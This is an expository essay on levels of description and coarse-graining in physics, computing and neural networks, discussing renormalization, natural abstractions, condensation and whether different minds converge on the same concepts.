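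Memory may not be the least reliable part of a GPU. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of Nvidia processors, memory errors occurred once every 26,093 hours of operation per machine, while faults in other processor hardware and connections occurred once every 800 hours. However, the comparison excludes memory errors that the hardware failed to contain, which made up 61% of all errors not caused by users' programs.

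Reading memory can also corrupt data stored nearby. A common type of memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge and refreshes it many times a second. If a program opens the same row of cells tens of thousands of times between refreshes, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called *Rowhammer*. In the logical description, reading one address can never change another. Attackers have used the effect to alter data they had no permission to write. The errors typically cluster beside heavily used rows.

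A description can get every bit right and still fail, because someone can learn a secret from what it leaves out. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. There are about 209 billion possible passwords, and the program answers "no" to every wrong one, but it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses if the timing is clear. Power consumption can similarly reveal a secret key if the chip does more work for a 1 than for a 0.

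A programmer can close the timing leak by making the program always check all eight letters. Every guess then takes the same time to check, so it is safe to leave the time out of the description again.

### When a gas stops behaving like a fluid

The fluid equations assume that atoms collide often enough to share out their energy locally. The warning sign that they don't is the *Knudsen number*:

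$$Kn = \frac{\lambda}{L},$$

where λ is the average distance an atom travels between collisions and L is the distance over which the flow changes appreciably. For helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, λ is about 0.2 micrometres, and it grows in proportion as the pressure falls. The boundaries between the cases below are conventional and approximate.

| Helium flowing through | Knudsen number | Suitable description |
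|---|---|---|
| A 1 cm pipe at atmospheric pressure | 0.00002 | Fluid equations |
| A 5 micrometre channel at atmospheric pressure | 0.04 | Fluid equations, corrected for gas slipping along the walls |
| A 1 cm pipe at a hundred-thousandth of an atmosphere | 2 | Boltzmann's equation |
| A 1 cm pipe at a ten-millionth of an atmosphere | 200 | Atoms flying from wall to wall |

The width of the pipe isn't always the right choice for L. A strong shock wave is only a few collision distances thick, so its Knudsen number can be 0.2 or more even in a wide pipe at atmospheric pressure. Balian lists shock waves, the thin layers of gas beside walls and very dilute gases as cases where the fluid description fails but Boltzmann's still holds.

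Suppose two plates a centimetre apart are at 200 and 400 kelvin, with helium at a ten-millionth of an atmosphere between them. Nearly every atom flies straight from one plate to the other, and the fast atoms from the hot plate carry energy to the cold one. If atoms leave each plate with speeds typical of its temperature, their average energy corresponds to 283 kelvin at every point in between. In the fluid equations, heat flows through a still gas only where the temperature varies, so they wrongly predict no heat flow between the plates.

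The cubes of helium 10 nanometres across held too few atoms for a precise average, but a cubic millimetre of this thin gas still contains about 2.4 billion, enough to fix their average energy to within about 0.002%. The trouble here is that the average combines two groups of atoms moving in opposite directions at different typical speeds.

Boltzmann's description keeps the groups separate, which takes only about 0.15 bits per atom more than the fluid description. The fluid description discards about 45 bits per atom at this pressure, so a third of one percent of the discarded information is enough to account for the entire flow of heat.

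Using Boltzmann's more detailed description everywhere would take a lot of computation. With 100 grid points for each position and velocity coordinate, it needs 10^12 numbers, while the fluid description needs five million. Engineers therefore often use Boltzmann's description only where the fluid equations fail, such as inside a shock wave.

### What to monitor

| Monitor | When to drop to a lower level |
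|---|---|
| Whether past macrostates improve a forecast made from the present one | If they do and no additional coarse variable removes the improvement |
| Whether systems in the same macrostate respond alike to the same intervention | If they respond differently, as in a spin echo |
| Two separate readings of the same bit | If they disagree more often than the known noise would explain |
| Corrected memory errors and their locations | If they become more frequent, cluster beside busy rows or affect several bits at once |
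| Running time and power use while a secret changes | If either one varies with the secret |
| The Knudsen number, using the shortest distance over which the flow changes | Above about 0.01, correct the fluid equations at the walls; above about 0.1, use Boltzmann's equation in that region |
| The list of queries | If a new query depends on something that the summary left out |

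## Arranging descriptions into several levels

One can apply coarse-graining maps in sequence. On a chip, one map takes electrons to voltages and another takes voltages to bits, so together they take electrons to bits. A description *refines* another if it determines the other. The voltages refine the bits, because 0.93 volts always means 1, but the bits don't refine the voltages.

Stacking descriptions in this way preserves closure. Suppose that knowing the electrons would not improve predictions of future voltages made from the current voltages, and that knowing the voltages would not improve predictions of future bits made from the current bits. Then knowing the electrons would not improve the predictions of future bits either. When closure is only approximate, the worst-case error across both steps is at most the sum of the worst-case errors of each step, provided that merging states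 never increases the chosen measure of distance.

In many pairs of good summaries, neither refines the other. A gear at 300 kelvin can turn at any speed, and a gear turning ten times a second can have any temperature, so neither its temperature nor its rotation speed determines the other. A description that gives both refines each of them, but the only summary that can be calculated from the temperature alone and also from the speed alone is a constant. Descriptions therefore form a branching network instead of a ladder. Even the computer's descriptions branch, since the electrons determine the chip's temperature but the bits don't.

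Joining two closed descriptions can produce one that isn't closed. Suppose a machine has two lamps and a hidden bit. At each tick it tosses a coin to set the left lamp, makes the right lamp match if the hidden bit is 0 and differ if it is 1, then resets the hidden bit with another coin toss. Each lamp alone behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, so knowing the microstate doesn't help predict it. But the hidden bit determines whether the lamps will match next, which nobody can predict from watching them.

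### Gaps between timescales

Chan, Lang and Jenner asked whether there are separate levels of abstraction or a smooth range of detail. The best answer from physics is that a level exists where there is a wide gap in speed between fast and slow processes. The fast processes settle before the slow ones have changed much, so a description can leave out the details of the fast processes and still predict the slow ones.

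For a Markov chain, one can find such gaps from its eigenvalues. Each *eigenvalue* is the factor by which some pattern in the probabilities shrinks at every tick. A pattern with eigenvalue 1 lasts forever, and one with a positive eigenvalue λ below 1 lasts for about −1/ln λ ticks.

Suppose an atom moves between two boxes joined by a pinhole. Each box has two chambers, and each chamber has a left and a right half, which makes eight states. At every tick the atom may change its half, its chamber and its box, each independently of the others. If a change has probability p, the corresponding eigenvalue of the transition matrix is 1 − 2p.

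| Part of the atom's location | Chance of changing per tick | Eigenvalue | Lasts for about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.4 ticks |
| Chamber | 0.005 | 0.99 | 100 ticks |
| Box | 0.000005 | 0.99999 | 100,000 ticks |

The chain's eight eigenvalues are 1, these three, and the products of any two or all three of them. Two of the eight (1 and 0.99999) correspond to patterns that last for at least 100,000 ticks, two more to patterns that last for about 100, and the other four to patterns that disappear almost at once. The number of eigenvalues above each gap is the number of states at that level, which is two for the boxes and four for the chambers. The gap between 0.99 and 0.99999 is easy to miss because the numbers are almost equal, but their timescales differ by a factor of 1,000.

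The atom's starting state carries 3 bits of information. About 1.9 bits remain after three ticks, 0.95 after a thousand and almost none after a million. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for plateaus like these.

If the eight states form a ring and the atom moves one place left or right with probability 1/4 each, the eigenvalues below 1 are 0.85, 0.5, 0.15 and 0, all but the last occurring twice. The corresponding timescales are 6.3, 1.4, 0.5 and 0 ticks. The atom's location blurs gradually, so no number of states is an obvious stopping point.

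Timescales in a gas form a smooth range with a gap above it. In helium at room pressure, a warm patch a micrometre across lasts about a nanosecond, one a millimetre across about a millisecond, and one filling the 25-litre box around a minute if nothing stirs the gas. Patches of intermediate sizes cover every timescale in between, so fluid descriptions come in a smooth range of detail. But the total energy of an isolated box never changes, so there is a clear gap between it and the longest-lasting patch. Engineers build very large gaps into computers. In the restoring circuit with 0.05 volts of noise, the bit lasts more than 10^22 times as long as a stage takes to settle.

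A description can be closed without a gap. The original three-state chain from the discussion of closure has eigenvalues of 1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the detail that merging removes fades almost as quickly as what it keeps. Symmetries can also produce closed levels without a gap. A slow variable may also be useless as a shared concept. For example, the parity of the ring of cells never changes, but it depends on every cell.

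### Peaks of regularity across sizes

The philosopher Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, describes levels as "local maxima of regularity and predictability". A graph of the regularity of objects' behaviour against their size, on a logarithmic scale, has peaks at the sizes of atoms and molecules, with valleys between them. Objects at a peak mostly interact with others at the same peak, so scientists can state simple laws about them.

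Wimsatt argues that people can't put the levels wherever they like. For example, a rule that adds a level whenever two similar objects join would put a cell at one level and a pair of cells at the next. This rule works for the first few divisions of an embryo, but then the cells specialise, divide at different rates and sometimes die, and an organism whose cell count is a power of two is no different in kind from one whose count isn't.

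Size alone doesn't determine an object's level either. Water molecules jostle a dust grain and a bacterium in much the same way, but they would hardly move a black hole of the same size, because it would be so much heavier. Wimsatt suggests comparing how two objects respond to each other. If one responds only to an average over many objects like the other, while the other responds to it as an individual, the first is at a higher level. For example, a piston is at a higher level than the gas atoms pushing on it, because it responds to their average push while each atom bounces off that particular piston.

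Effects sometimes leak between levels. Wimsatt helped program a Hewlett-Packard calculator whose designers had hidden the system's memory from its users. A bug let users create instructions that reached this memory. They could then control individual display elements, but they could also crash the machine in new ways and had to learn far more about its hardware.

Living things also use regularities at several levels, and prey evolve to be hard to predict, so Wimsatt expects the peaks to become broader and less distinct among organisms. Much of psychology and social science may have so many connections across sizes that it has no clear levels.

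The graph is a sketch, and Wimsatt gives no unit for regularity. Shalizi and Moore's predictive efficiency would be one way to quantify it. Wimsatt's levels also require wholes at one level to be parts at the next. This excludes some of the computer's levels, because a voltage is not part of a bit in the way that a transistor is part of a chip.

### Removing every second spin

*Renormalization* is a method for finding out how a system's laws change as one coarse-grains it repeatedly. The one-dimensional Ising chain is an example that one can work out exactly. Each magnet in the row, or *spin*, points up (+1) or down (−1), and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

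$$e^{K(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3 + s_3s_4 + \dots)}.$$

The *coupling* K is the strength of the interaction between neighbours relative to the temperature. When K is 1, neighbours agree 88% of the time.

To remove the second spin, add up the probabilities for its two values. It appears only in the factor $e^{Ks_2(s_1+s_3)}$, so the sum is $e^{2K} + e^{-2K}$ if its neighbours agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between those neighbours would make agreement $e^{2K'}$ times as likely as disagreement. The two descriptions therefore match if

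$$e^{2K'} = \frac{e^{2K} + e^{-2K}}{2}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2.$$

Here tanh K is the average product of two neighbouring spins, so the equation means that the correlation across two steps is the square of the correlation across one. Removing every second spin leaves another Ising chain with a weaker coupling, and one can repeat the procedure on that chain.

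| Distance between remaining spins | Coupling | Neighbours agree | Information neighbours share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.26 bits |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.08 bits |
| 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.009 bits |

This is the same as the earlier line of unreliable repeaters, with a 12% chance of error at each step. However large K is at first, the coupling eventually approaches zero, and widely separated spins behave like independent coin tosses.

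Some details disappear much sooner. Suppose the couplings alternate between 1.47 and 0.77. Each removed spin has one coupling of each kind, so a single step turns them all into 0.66, exactly as if they had all started at 1. Physicists call a detail *irrelevant* if it shrinks under repeated coarse-graining and *relevant* if it grows. (Strictly, they define both terms near a fixed point, a set of couplings that the procedure leaves unchanged.)

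Removing every second spin strengthens a weak magnetic field, which adds a term h for each spin, by multiplying a small h by about 1 + tanh 2K. If K starts at 1 and h at 0.01, repeated removal raises h to 0.020, 0.037 and 0.059, and it then settles near 0.074. An isolated spin in the original field would have an average value of only 0.01, but neighbours in the chain reinforce one another and raise the average to 0.074. Once the remaining spins are nearly independent, the field alone must produce this average.

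Materials with different microscopic details can behave alike at large scales if they differ only in irrelevant ways. This fact comes closer than natural latents do to explaining why the same few quantities are useful in systems made of completely different parts.

### Renormalization and information at a distance

Information at a distance concerns the particular state of a system. In the Ising chain, one spin carries hardly any information about another eight places away. Renormalization tracks the couplings and fields, which are parameters of the probability distribution over states. If someone already knows these parameters, measuring the spins gives no further information about them. But if the field is unknown, any long stretch of spins gives a good estimate of it, just as many flips of a coin give a good estimate of its unknown bias. The field is then approximately a natural latent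 between distant stretches.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) combined the two ideas in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*. They chose the summary of a small block of spins that shares the most information with the block's surroundings, excluding a buffer of spins around the block. The block, buffer and surroundings play the same roles as X, Z and Y in Wentworth's definition. The main difference is that Koch-Janusz and Ringel fix the number of summary variables in advance and look for the best ones, whereas Wentworth requires the summary to keep all the shared information.

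In the one-dimensional chain, their rule leads to the procedure of removing spins. On a two-dimensional grid, they trained a neural network to summarise each block of four spins with one variable. The network gave all four spins equal weight, which is close to the majority vote that physicists already used. They also tested it on a model of a grid covered by dominoes, whose large-scale behaviour resembles an electric field. The network found the field without being given the theory, and it ignored pairs of unrelated spins that they had added as noise.

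Repeated coarse-graining makes the two-dimensional Ising model look more disordered above its critical temperature and more ordered below it. Koch-Janusz and Ringel located this temperature to within 1% by repeating their procedure up to four times on grids of 128 by 128 spins. At the critical temperature, large regions of aligned spins contain smaller islands of the same shapes, which contain still smaller ones, so no size stands out as a level.

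Later papers proved parts of the connection. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) shows that if a system's energy has only short-range interactions, a summary that keeps all of a block's information about its surroundings never increases the range of those interactions. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) shows that, for systems that a field theory describes, the best compressed summaries pick out the same quantities that renormalization ranks as most relevant.

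Someone still has to choose what counts as relevant information. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that most renormalization methods need the system's patterns to be ordered in advance, such as from small to large. The information method instead needs a target variable to predict, so it depends on the choice of queries.

### Different summaries for different parts

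A chip with a thousand wires has no single natural latent that covers the whole chip. A summary containing all thousand bits fails the redundancy test, because a patch of one wire reveals only that wire's bit. *The Plan 2025 Update* proposes breaking up the summary and looking for components that are natural latents over different chunks of the system. The bit on one wire is a natural latent over patches along that wire, so the test can help divide the circuit into wires. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that this works "to some extent".

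They also want to know why people so often draw high-level descriptions as *string diagrams*, which are boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram. They hope to prove that every high-level description can take this form, or to find a more general format if some can't.

One commenter thought that such diagrams are common because people can't keep track of many interacting causes. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, since it would need arrows between almost everything, but people do draw diagrams of the computer program that simulates the molecules. This is a serious objection, because if people only diagram systems that are easy to diagram, the popularity of diagrams is weak evidence about the physical world.

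Wentworth and Lorell also want to go back down a level, by generating a realistic low-level state from a summary. This is easy for the Ising chain. With K at 1, a removed spin points up 98% of the time if both its neighbours do, and 50% of the time if they disagree. But for a small patch of a more complicated system, they would first need a realistic state for the patch's whole boundary, which they don't know how to generate.

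### Condensation

Suppose two gears turn on separate axles inside one warm machine. All the patches of metal share a temperature, but each gear has its own speed. The temperature and the two speeds are independent, and each has two equally likely values. We take two patches from each gear and ignore their random rattling. If the summary contains only the temperature, it omits the speed that each gear's two patches share, so the mediation error is 2 bits. Adding both speeds to the summary removes this error, but the redundancy error becomes 1 bit because the other gear's speed can't be determined from a patch of one gear.

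Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles this by attaching a latent $Y_S$ to every set S of parts, though most of these latents may be empty. Here the temperature belongs to the set of all four patches, and each speed belongs to the two patches of its own gear. The only firm rule is that the latents whose sets include a part must be enough to reconstruct that part.

*Condensation*, an introduction by Abram Demski, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk has to fetch every notebook with at least one matching tag, and the aim is to keep the amount of text fetched as small as possible. For a question about a set A of parts, the cost is

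$$\chi(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \emptyset} H(Y_S|\text{all } Y_T \text{ with } T \supsetneq S).$$

The sum covers every latent whose set overlaps A, and counts only the information that the latents for larger sets don't already contain. It can't be less than $H(X_A)$, the entropy of the parts themselves. If the two are equal for every A, the condensation is *perfect*.

The gears have a perfect condensation. Answering a question about both patches of one gear requires fetching 2 bits, one for the temperature and one for the speed. If each patch were stored separately, the clerk would fetch the same information twice, for a total of 4 bits.

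According to Eisenstat's agreement theorem, if two people find perfect condensations of the same parts, then for each set S of those parts, each person's latents for S and the sets that contain it together determine the other's. The two people may divide the information differently among these sets, but the total is the same. Eisenstat also proved an approximate version.

*A summary of condensation* gives two conditions for a perfect condensation to exist. Each part in a latent's set must reveal that latent on its own, and latents can depend on one another only through the latents for larger sets. An example with 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Each point roughly shows where its cluster's centre is, and each centre roughly shows where its group is.

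Some systems don't come close to having latents that match all their entropies. One example is the earlier trio of bits, in which the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Each bit has 1 bit of entropy, any two together have 2, and all three together also have 2. To match these entropies, each pair would need a latent of 1 bit and all three would need to share a latent of −1 bit, but entropy can't be negative. *Condensation* also warns that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks is rather artificial.

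*Elementary condensation* (2026) applied the score to features that standard methods had extracted from small language models. On artificial data with known shared facts, features from a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are usually inactive, achieved 86% of the best possible improvement. Principal component analysis, a much older method, did better when the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared. These tests suggest the score is useful for comparing methods, but they don't test the agreement theorem, which would require comparing the concepts in two good condensations.

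Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* discusses a looser standard, in which a latent must be recoverable from enough of the parts in its set but need not be recoverable from each one. Eisenstat outlines agreement theorems for this standard but wants less artificial examples of where they apply. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that low costs guarantee the recovery and independence that this standard requires, while the converse needs a stronger assumption.

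Matching individual latents works best when levels differ greatly in size. For example, one latent might describe a tree's overall position and another the shape of one branch. An observer can work out the tree's position without looking at a small branch, so the two latents are easy to separate. But if the branch makes up much of the tree, information about its shape gets mixed up with information about the tree's position.

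A random walk has no separate levels. Suppose a walk has 1,000 steps, each one place left or right at random. One person summarises it by its position at step 500, then adds steps 250 and 750, and so on. Another starts with step 480. The position at step 480 gives the position at step 500 to within about 4.5 places, and the second person's finer details narrow this further. No latent in one summary exactly matches a latent in the other, but a few latents from either summary nearly determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat hopes to prove something similar for the Ising model near its critical temperature, which would show how far two renormalization schemes agree. If this works, people could translate between descriptions even where the level of detail varies smoothly.

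### Factored space models

*Causal graphs* use arrows between variables to show which ones influence which. They can fail when one variable is a summary of others. Let X be the energies of all the atoms in a gas, Y their average, and Z the reading of a slightly noisy thermometer that responds to Y. Once Y is known, X adds no information about Z, and once X is known, Y adds none either, because it can be calculated from X. Under the rules for reading independence from a graph, these two facts would imply that X and Y carry no information about Z, which is false, so no causal graph can represent all three variables correctly.

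Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, avoid this by starting from independent sources of randomness, called *factors*. A possible state of the world is one choice of value for each factor, and every other variable is a function of these choices. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories don't overlap, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. (There is a more careful definition of history for when some information is already known.)

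There is a proof that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record whether they match, the first coin and the record are independent, but only because the second coin is fair. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the first coin gives a little information about whether they match. The two coins stay independent of each other whatever their biases.

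For the gear's two summaries, let the factors be the velocities of the atoms in one patch, rounded so that each has finitely many values. The average velocity, which shows how fast the gear is turning, and the spread around it, which shows the temperature, both depend on every atom. They therefore have the same history and are not structurally independent. If the velocities follow an exact bell curve, the average and the spread are independent before rounding, but this usually fails for other distributions. Ordering variables by history also differs from ordering them by detail, because two variables with the same history each count as coming before the other, yet neither of these summaries refines the other.

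A factored space can include one atom's velocity, one gear's speed and the temperature of the whole machine, even if no single part reveals them all. It is useful for checking how variables at different levels are related, but it doesn't identify which variables make good summaries. Someone also has to find the factors. Treating the entire state as one factor always gives a valid model, but then every variable that isn't constant has the same history and the model contains no useful structure. Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in applying the theory to neural networks but have not yet developed a way to do it.

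## Judging whether a level depends on the observer

Wentworth's argument from chaos applies to any observer of a gas, because collisions enlarge measurement errors at the same rate for a person, an alien or a superintelligence. *The Plan 2025 Update* concludes that, after a short time, only the gas's energy, particle count and volume help anyone predict its motion.

Better instruments hardly change this. If each collision multiplies an error by ten, as on the billiard table, an observer who measures every atom a billion times more precisely can follow the atoms for only nine more collisions. In helium at room pressure, nine collisions take less than two nanoseconds.

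Wentworth and Lorell call this a territory-first argument, because it depends on the gas and hardly involves minds. A mind-first argument would start by training several kinds of neural network on data from the physical world and checking whether the networks represent the same things. Wentworth and Lorell have mostly worked on the first approach and consider the second much less developed.

Wentworth claims that reasoning has to use these natural summaries to be both efficient and correct, not that every mind has to use them. Replying to a critical post from 2024, *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth wrote that a capable system could avoid them by simulating everything in detail, but might need exponentially more computation or data. It could also use a summary that doesn't match the world, which takes little computation but gives wrong predictions. For a mole of helium, a computer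 performing 10^18 operations per second would need about six weeks just to update each position and velocity once, while calculating the pressure from the energy and volume takes one multiplication and one division.

### What an observer senses and wants

Pressure may seem natural only to observers who care about large-scale things. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) suggested to Wentworth that someone who cared only about one particle's position would have no use for pressure. Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still summarise everything in the gas's present state that helps predict where the particle will be later. Soto answered that knowing the pressure doesn't help anyone locate the particle.

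Both are right. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a marked atom will be in the left half of the box in an hour. The probability is 50% at any pressure, so the three numbers are a sufficient statistic for this query, but so is a constant, which is shorter. Chaos limits how much information about the gas is worth remembering for any observer, and the observer's queries determine how much of that information they need.

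Wentworth added that observers can't freely choose which macrostates to track, because their senses determine which states they can tell apart. Soto concluded that observers with different senses might end up with different summaries, and Wentworth agreed.

The summary an observer needs also depends on how far ahead they look. For a forecast an hour ahead, the energy, particle count and volume are enough. Over a microsecond, patches of gas about 0.03 millimetres across keep their separate temperatures, so a forecast that short needs the temperature of each patch, and a 25-litre box contains nearly a trillion of them. The physics determines which summary suits each timescale, but not which timescale an observer should care about.

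Soto then asked about an AI system that came to care about some molecular detail and whose concepts might shift until people could no longer understand them. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. If the players of a game learn how to win only near the end, they do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools until then. An agent in that position has reason to learn many summaries and to pick up new ones when it needs them. Humans have done this with infrared light, which they can't see but can detect with thermal cameras. Soto found it reasonable to expect such agents to end up with similar concepts, but wanted more quantitative arguments.

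Another reader thought that this conceded too much to the observer. One can define the centre of America as the point with half the population on either side, but hardly anything depends on where that point is, whereas pressure affects many things. Soto replied that this argument is circular, because one has to decide which effects count before ranking summaries by their effects. Counting all possible effects doesn't help, because every summary would then do equally well, just as any summary can do well if people choose the queries after seeing it. Wentworth's rule of asking about everything far away, using locality to determine the variables, is the best available way to avoid this circularity.

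### One grid with two scoring rules

*Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates the effect of goals with a simple game. An agent sees a six-by-six grid of pixels, each randomly black or white. It can move a cursor around the grid and flip the color of the pixel underneath. One agent scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. If it has to keep its program short, it will probably group the pixels into top and bottom. With unlimited memory it wouldn't have to group them, because it could store a separate instruction for every pixel.

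A second agent scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner four-by-four square, so it will probably sort the pixels into rim and centre. Each half of the grid contains ten rim pixels and eight inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. The two agents have the same world, senses and limit on program length, but their summaries share nothing.

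The post concludes that minds converge only if their senses, environments, constraints and goals are all similar. With so many conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

Wentworth accepts that the environments have to be mostly the same, but thinks different senses only mean that agents need to be more capable before they converge. Goals and constraints can differ too, provided they reward general-purpose abilities and the agents acquire those abilities. Finding such agents that still don't converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. Wentworth also expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural abstractions, so that weaker agents may use different subsets of it but not a continuous range of alternatives.

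This reply makes the hypothesis testable, but it also lets defenders of the hypothesis dismiss any agent that fails to converge by saying the agent isn't general enough. To prevent this, researchers would have to decide how to measure generality before comparing the agents' concepts.

Being able to learn a concept is also different from learning it unprompted. People can understand the dance honeybees use to show one another where flowers are, but only because some people wanted to and spent years studying it. One commenter on the post pointed out that agents sometimes have a practical reason to learn each other's concepts. If both agents in the game played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves, so each would learn both ways of dividing the grid.

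But the game is a poor model of the physical world. Its pixels are independent, so no part of the grid gives any information about another, and a summary of what distant parts share would be empty. Only the scoring rule gives an agent a reason to group the pixels, whereas the parts of a tree have much in common whether or not anyone has a goal involving trees. A fairer test of how much goals matter would give agents different tasks in a world that already has some structure.

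### Choices that the atoms don't settle

A 2026 essay argues that even in the gas example, physicists make choices that the microscopic facts don't determine. For instance, to define entropy by counting microstates, they have to divide the continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and the count depends on their size.

The choice of cell size barely affects predictions. Halving the width of the cells in all six dimensions adds 6 bits per atom to the entropy of every macrostate. Doubling the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature adds 1 bit per atom with either size of cell, and predictions depend only on such differences in entropy. Choosing which variables to track has much larger effects, as the spin echo showed.

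The essay also notes that the laws of motion alone can't explain why entropy rises towards the future and not the past. Physicists usually also assume that the universe began with extremely low entropy. The gas's behaviour therefore depends on something outside the box, the state of the early universe, but that state doesn't depend on who is observing.

A more serious objection is that physics may be a patchwork of theories, each suited to its own scale, that don't fit together smoothly. Sunlight passing through ripples in a swimming pool forms bright lines on the floor. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along these lines. The wave theory predicts finite brightness and fine fringes, but physicists need ideas from both theories to explain the pattern. According to the essay, concepts learned at one scale may therefore not carry over to another.

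Wentworth can accept a patchwork, because the hypothesis requires good summaries, not a single theory uniting them. But the objection weakens the case for convergence between very different minds. A creature the size of a molecule would encounter few of the things people have words for, and it might have no reason to build the instruments that would reveal them.

### Patterns that earn their place

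Some philosophers take a middle position, which began with Daniel Dennett's 1991 article about whether beliefs are real. Dennett argued that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, neither identifiable lumps of brain tissue nor fictions, and that they count as real because people can predict so much by using them.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, applies this idea to a sealed box of fluid. One description lists about 10^24 atoms and mentions no fluid. Another gives the density, pressure and temperature at each point of a continuous fluid and mentions no atoms. Wallace considers three ways to relate them before turning to Dennett's:

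- The two theories might simply be separate, with neither more basic than the other. But physicists can derive the fluid equations from the behaviour of the atoms, so this leaves a well-understood connection unexplained.
- The fluid might be nothing but the atoms added together. But atoms are isolated points in empty space, which are very unlike a continuous fluid. In the clearest derivations that Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to the slowest, broadest waves in the arrangement of the atoms.
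- The fluid might be a convenient fiction. But atoms are themselves summaries of something deeper, so someone who took this view would have to treat atoms, tables and scientists as fictions too.

Wallace argues instead that the fluid is a pattern in the atoms' behaviour, and that the pattern is real because theories that include it explain and predict so much.

Part of this account doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Under suitable conditions, a small set of variables calculated from the atoms approximately follows a law of its own, which is what closure requires. Wallace stresses that there is "nothing pragmatic" about this claim, because it is mathematical. Convenience affects only the choice of words. For example, one can assign a mass to each region of the fluid or a density to each point, and the equations are the same.

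Dennett imagined alien scientists who could predict a person's behaviour atom by atom. They wouldn't need the concept of belief to do this, but they would still be missing something if they didn't know that much simpler predictions work. Similarly, the fluid equations would hold for an observer who never used them.

Wallace acknowledges that it is hard to explain what calling a pattern real adds, since a scientist who uses the fluid equations but calls the fluid a fiction makes the same predictions. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross prefer a more objective standard, which is whether the pattern compresses information from some physically possible point of view. This is similar in spirit to Shalizi and Moore's predictive efficiency. Neither standard limits how many real patterns a system can have, so the middle position supports the existence of levels but doesn't show that different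 minds will choose the same ones.

### Four separate disagreements

People on both sides often argue about whether abstractions are natural as though it were one question.

| Question | What the evidence supports | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Do good summaries exist? | Yes. The gas law works for anyone who tests it, and hardly anyone in the debate denies this. | How much of the world has summaries as good as a gas's |
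| Are they few and distinct? | In some systems. The atom moving between boxes has clear levels, but the ring of eight states doesn't. | Whether distinct summaries are the rule for everyday objects |
| Do goals select among them? | Yes, at least for agents with narrow goals or limited abilities. | Whether broad goals remove the differences |
| Do different minds find the same ones? | Partly, in the systems that researchers have compared. | Whether the cause is the world or what the minds have in common |

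The translation theorem can't settle the last question, because it assumes that two agents make the same predictions about the same parts of the world. Most available evidence comes from neural networks.

### How far neural networks agree

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their best-known test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for each caption, using a language model trained without pictures, and counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models had more matches.

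A later paper, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), suggests that part of the apparent convergence was an artefact with two causes. A network that represents each picture with thousands of numbers will look somewhat similar to any other network by chance when the test has only 1,024 pictures. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more opportunities to match by chance.

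Gröger and colleagues estimated how much similarity chance would produce by shuffling the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched, then recalculating the best score many times. They counted only the similarity above that level. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability was 0.86 before this correction and 0.45 after it. For the test that counts shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly distinguishes agreement about relations between items from agreement about distances.

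Even the agreement about neighbours turned out to be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with many more candidate pictures. The two models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed on roughly 35% to 62% in the larger collections, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the fall.

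The ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items are the closest 1% and may be only vaguely similar, whereas the ten nearest out of 15 million have to be very close matches. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbours might then be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1% at every collection size, the agreement between the models stayed about the same.

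The researchers also checked whether vision and language models agreed less because short captions leave out visual detail. Longer captions improved agreement at first, but the improvement levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement among good vision models. When the researchers ranked language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newest ones did not continue the upward trend.

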